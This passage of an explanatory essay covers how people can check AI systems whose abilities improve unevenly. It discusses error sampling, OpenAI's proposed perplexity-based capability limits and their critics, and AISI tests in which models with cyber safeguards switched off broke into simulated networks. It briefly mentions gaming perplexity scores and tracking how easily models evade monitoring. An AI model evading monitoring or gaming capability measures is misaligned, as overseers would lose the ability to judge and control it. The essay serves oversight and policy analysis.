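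Experiments with opposing arguments are broadly consistent with this. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants who read arguments for both answers did better when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher. When Jain and colleagues showed people arguments for and against each sentence, the arguments neither helped nor misled them. Hearing both sides may make people less likely to trust a wrong answer, but it doesn't give them the knowledge to recognize the right one.

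### Looking for errors in the right places

Local unevenness also makes checking harder, because good results on one task are weak evidence of good results on a task that looks similar. Overseers can address this by testing each type of task separately. Suppose an AI system handles ten types of legal letter in equal numbers and makes errors in 3% of them overall. Its error rate might be 1% for nine of the types and 21% for the tenth. An expert who reads 100 letters chosen at random would typically find about three errors, two of them in the tenth type, which could easily look like coincidence. An expert who reads 30 letters of each type would typically find about six errors in the tenth type and at most one in most of the others.

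This helps only if the overseer divides the letters in the right way. The errors might depend on something nobody thought of, such as whether a letter mentions two dates. A random sample of real work is therefore a useful addition to planned tests. It is especially useful because, in Gans's model, users' questions fall disproportionately into the largest gaps in an AI's knowledge. The sample should include outputs the AI was confident about, because most of the remaining errors in the fact-checking experiment were in outputs of that kind.

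Samples have to be fairly large to rule out rare errors. If an expert finds nothing wrong in 100 randomly chosen outputs, the overseer can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 outputs with no errors, or 3,000 for ten types of letter. Most organizations will have to save that effort for the types where a mistake would do the most harm. A new model may also fail in different places, so they would need to repeat at least some of the tests after each upgrade.

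All of this assumes that experts recognize an error when they read it. Margondai and colleagues suggest measuring how often they do by planting known errors and counting how many the experts find. The result can also correct the estimated error rate. If experts find errors in 0.9% of real outputs but catch only 30% of the planted ones, the true rate is probably closer to 0.9% / 0.3, or 3%.

The correction works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. People will tend to plant errors they understand, so the test will probably make the checkers look better than they are. This bias is likely to be greatest in fields where AI is furthest ahead, because its real mistakes there may be ones nobody would think to plant.

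## Safety limits based on a single capability score

Besides checking AI's work, people could limit how capable AI becomes until they can monitor it. To agree on such a limit, companies would need a way to measure capability, and in November 2026 OpenAI proposed a number called *perplexity*. Whether one number is enough depends on how evenly AI improves. A limit on general capability also limits dangerous abilities if they improve along with other abilities, but otherwise a model could stay within the limit and still be dangerous.

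### How perplexity works

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The score depends only on the probability it gave to the token that actually came. Suppose two models read "Before you leave, please", and the next four words are "close the front door". (Each word counts as one token here, and the numbers are invented.)

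| Actual next word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| close | 12.5% | 25% |
| the | 50% | 62.5% |
| front | 25% | 50% |
| door | 25% | 80% |
| All four multiplied | 1/256 | 1/16 |
| **Perplexity** | **4** | **2** |
| **Log-perplexity** | **1.39** | **0.69** |

Perplexity is 1 divided by the fourth root of the product (the fourth root because there are four words). On average, model A is as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely words, and model B as someone choosing between two. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called loss, and lower values are better for both measures.

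Developers measure loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning. OpenAI measures it on a fixed sample of its own code that it kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from 2.7 to 2.1 between GPT-3.5, which ran early ChatGPT, and the mathematics model.

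### OpenAI's proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues that AI gets its intelligence mainly from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that other training methods mostly put that intelligence to use. This resembles the "deep" reading of benchmark scores, in which one underlying ability drives many others. Pachocki suggests that companies use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to compare models and to help set shared safety standards.

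The timing was partly a response to news from Anthropic. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) describes researchers' alarm after METR reported that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, and after an Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased model.

A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control an AI far beyond their understanding, even if it perfectly shared human goals.

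They call perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ" and want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Perplexity also has no human reference point, so nobody can tell from a loss of 0.76 how far a model exceeds people at anything.

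### When a model is more capable than its score suggests

Any general score leaves some uncertainty about a particular ability. In Zhu's benchmark analysis, an average of eleven benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in scores on tests of professional and agent-style work. The remaining spread is √(1 − 0.77), or about 48% of the original. So if models' scores on a dangerous task typically vary by 10 points either side of the average, knowing their general scores only narrows that to about 5 points. A safe limit would have to be low enough to block models that are unusually good at the dangerous task, so it would also block many models that aren't.

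Perplexity leaves more uncertainty than this because it does not reflect anything a model learns after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this objection in a reply to Pachocki, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He compares OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports these figures.

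| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 came largely from reinforcement learning.

The mismatch between perplexity and capability is just as large over a longer period. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Perplexity alone would therefore not have shown the speedup reported in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which finds that the best general score began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reinforcement learning.

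Kaplan also argues that a limit on loss would push companies towards smaller pretrained models with more reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also use the wait to find better ways to train models, so progress might jump once the limit was raised.

His other objection is that perplexity is easy to game. If model B's developer cut the probability of "door" from 80% to 0.01%, its perplexity would rise from 2 to about 19, although it would predict the other three words as well as before. Ivanov's extreme example, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, is a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be highly capable. Auditors would catch anything that crude, but they might miss subtler changes.

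Even honest companies' figures are hard to compare, because each company measures loss on its own data and divides text into tokens differently. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.80 per token and its tokens average four characters, while another has a loss of 0.90 per token and its tokens average five. The second model has the higher loss per token but the lower loss per character, 0.18 instead of 0.20. Measuring loss on the same text and in the same unit would fix this, but companies would have to keep that text out of their training data.

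### How much a perplexity limit would slow progress

Vladimir Ivanov tried to measure how much models improve without better pretraining. He compared 19 openly available reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, using a measure of perplexity that doesn't depend on how a model divides text. Among models with the same perplexity, those released a year later scored 6.9 points higher on Epoch's index. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of their progress would have continued under a fixed perplexity limit (confidence interval 35% to 75%).

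At those rates, a gain that now takes one year would take almost two. Ivanov says a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, assuming his results also apply to the leading commercial models, though he doubts they do. Companies under a limit would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning, so the real slowdown could be smaller.

OpenAI's best answer is that a partial limit is still useful and that perplexity was never meant to be the only measure. Kaplan himself says Pachocki proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements". Better training methods can lower loss without extra computing power, so a limit on perplexity would catch progress that a limit on computing power would miss. Developers can also measure perplexity before reinforcement learning has drawn out a model's abilities, which gives them time to prepare.

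Recent data also make pretraining look more important than it did in 2025. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR's analysis of OpenAI's figures, finds that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At those rates, it fell further in the nine months after February 2026 than in the three years before. OpenAI's sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a product of how OpenAI measured it. Another possible problem is that newer models train more on code, but Ivanov got much the same results with code, web text and other writing.

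Choosing where to set a limit is still hard. OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70 but can't say which abilities will appear there. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart.

### Whether a general score would have warned of better hacking

Cybersecurity offers a test because the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has different models try to break into the same simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended one. AISI then built harder networks. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had broken into the hardest network in every completed run. The slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

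GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which would be unlikely if its true success rate were below about 78%. But the result doesn't show that a member of the public could use the tested models to break into a real company. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. A setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

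General scores gave little warning of this, because Epoch's index showed faster progress only after GPT-6 Astra already existed. The record on the index rose about 12 points in the ten months to June 2026, to roughly 162, which is an ordinary pace. It then reached 169 with GPT-6 Astra in September and 174 with Fable 5.2 in November, according to Epoch AI's November newsletter. This gain of another 12 points in five months was about 1.7 times the usual rate.

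Hacking ability seems to have risen much more suddenly than the index. If GPT-5.6 Sol was close to the June record, about seven index points separated a model that always failed from one that always succeeded. By comparison, going from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI takes about 13. As with ARC-AGI-3, either the test has an unusually steep slope or GPT-6 improved more at this skill than at most others. The head start may also have made the change look sharper than it was.

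Perplexity was more useful in one respect, because OpenAI's loss had been falling quickly since February, which gave the company reason to expect stronger models. But OpenAI published the figures only in late November, and a falling loss doesn't show whether the next advance will be in hacking or mathematics. The change in trend is also much easier to see now than it would have been after one or two models.

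The most specific warning was Mythos Preview's success in April, but specialists still couldn't tell from it how fast the ability would grow. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected its hardest test to hold "for a lot longer".

### Separate limits for each danger

Most leading companies already have safety frameworks that treat each danger separately. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) explains that developers name dangerous abilities in advance, test models for them, and link the results to decisions about developing or releasing a model. Some assessments compare how well novices carry out a simulated task with and without the model's help. Anthropic also has a separate threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research.

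Separate limits for each dangerous capability suit uneven progress better than a limit on one general score. They would allow a model that is very good at mathematics but poor at hacking, and they can catch a model whose hacking ability is far ahead of its general score. When a model exceeds one of these limits, developers also learn which safeguards to strengthen, such as those against cyberattacks, which they can't learn from a high general score.

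But developers have to think of a danger before they can test for it. The tests also become too easy as models improve. Companies justify releasing a model partly by showing that it can't do something dangerous, and they can show this only while it fails the relevant test. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that few such tests remain and suggests using problems that nobody has solved yet. AISI's hardest network can no longer show that GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability is below some safe level, and a harder one takes time to build.

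Specialist tests can be slow as well. AISI published its result more than two months after GPT-6 Astra came out. Companies test their own models earlier, but a poor setup can hide what a model can do, as happened on ARC-AGI-3.

### Using both

The two approaches fail in different ways, which is a good reason to combine them. Companies could use a general score to decide when to test, and separate limits to determine what they may do given the results. If a dangerous ability can go from rare to reliable within seven points on Epoch's index, testing every three points would give developers a chance to detect it partway through that change. At the index's pace from June to November 2026, this would require a full round of tests about every five weeks.

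General scores can also help forecast particular abilities. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six forecasting methods, including some that first predict a model's general ability and then use it to predict scores on tests of agents. Such forecasts would be least reliable for abilities that suddenly start improving faster than the rest, as hacking seems to have done.

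A limit on the general score would be a backstop against dangers nobody has thought to test for. It would have to be fairly strict, because an unknown ability might be well above the average, but strict limits also hold back useful models. It would still miss an untested ability that rose while the general score stayed low.

Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than the dispute suggests. According to Faisal, Kaplan wants companies to track a general score taken after reinforcement learning, how easily models can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The general score would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5, which perplexity did not. However, the score is available later in development, and it depends on benchmarks that eventually become too easy for models. Companies could use perplexity as an early warning and base the limit on the later score.

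Outsiders would have to trust the companies' figures under either plan, because the most capable models are often unreleased. Kaplan proposes placing independent auditors inside companies to check those figures. METR's review at Anthropic shows that such access is possible, but Anthropic's redactions suggest that a shared limit would need clearer rules about what auditors may see and publish.
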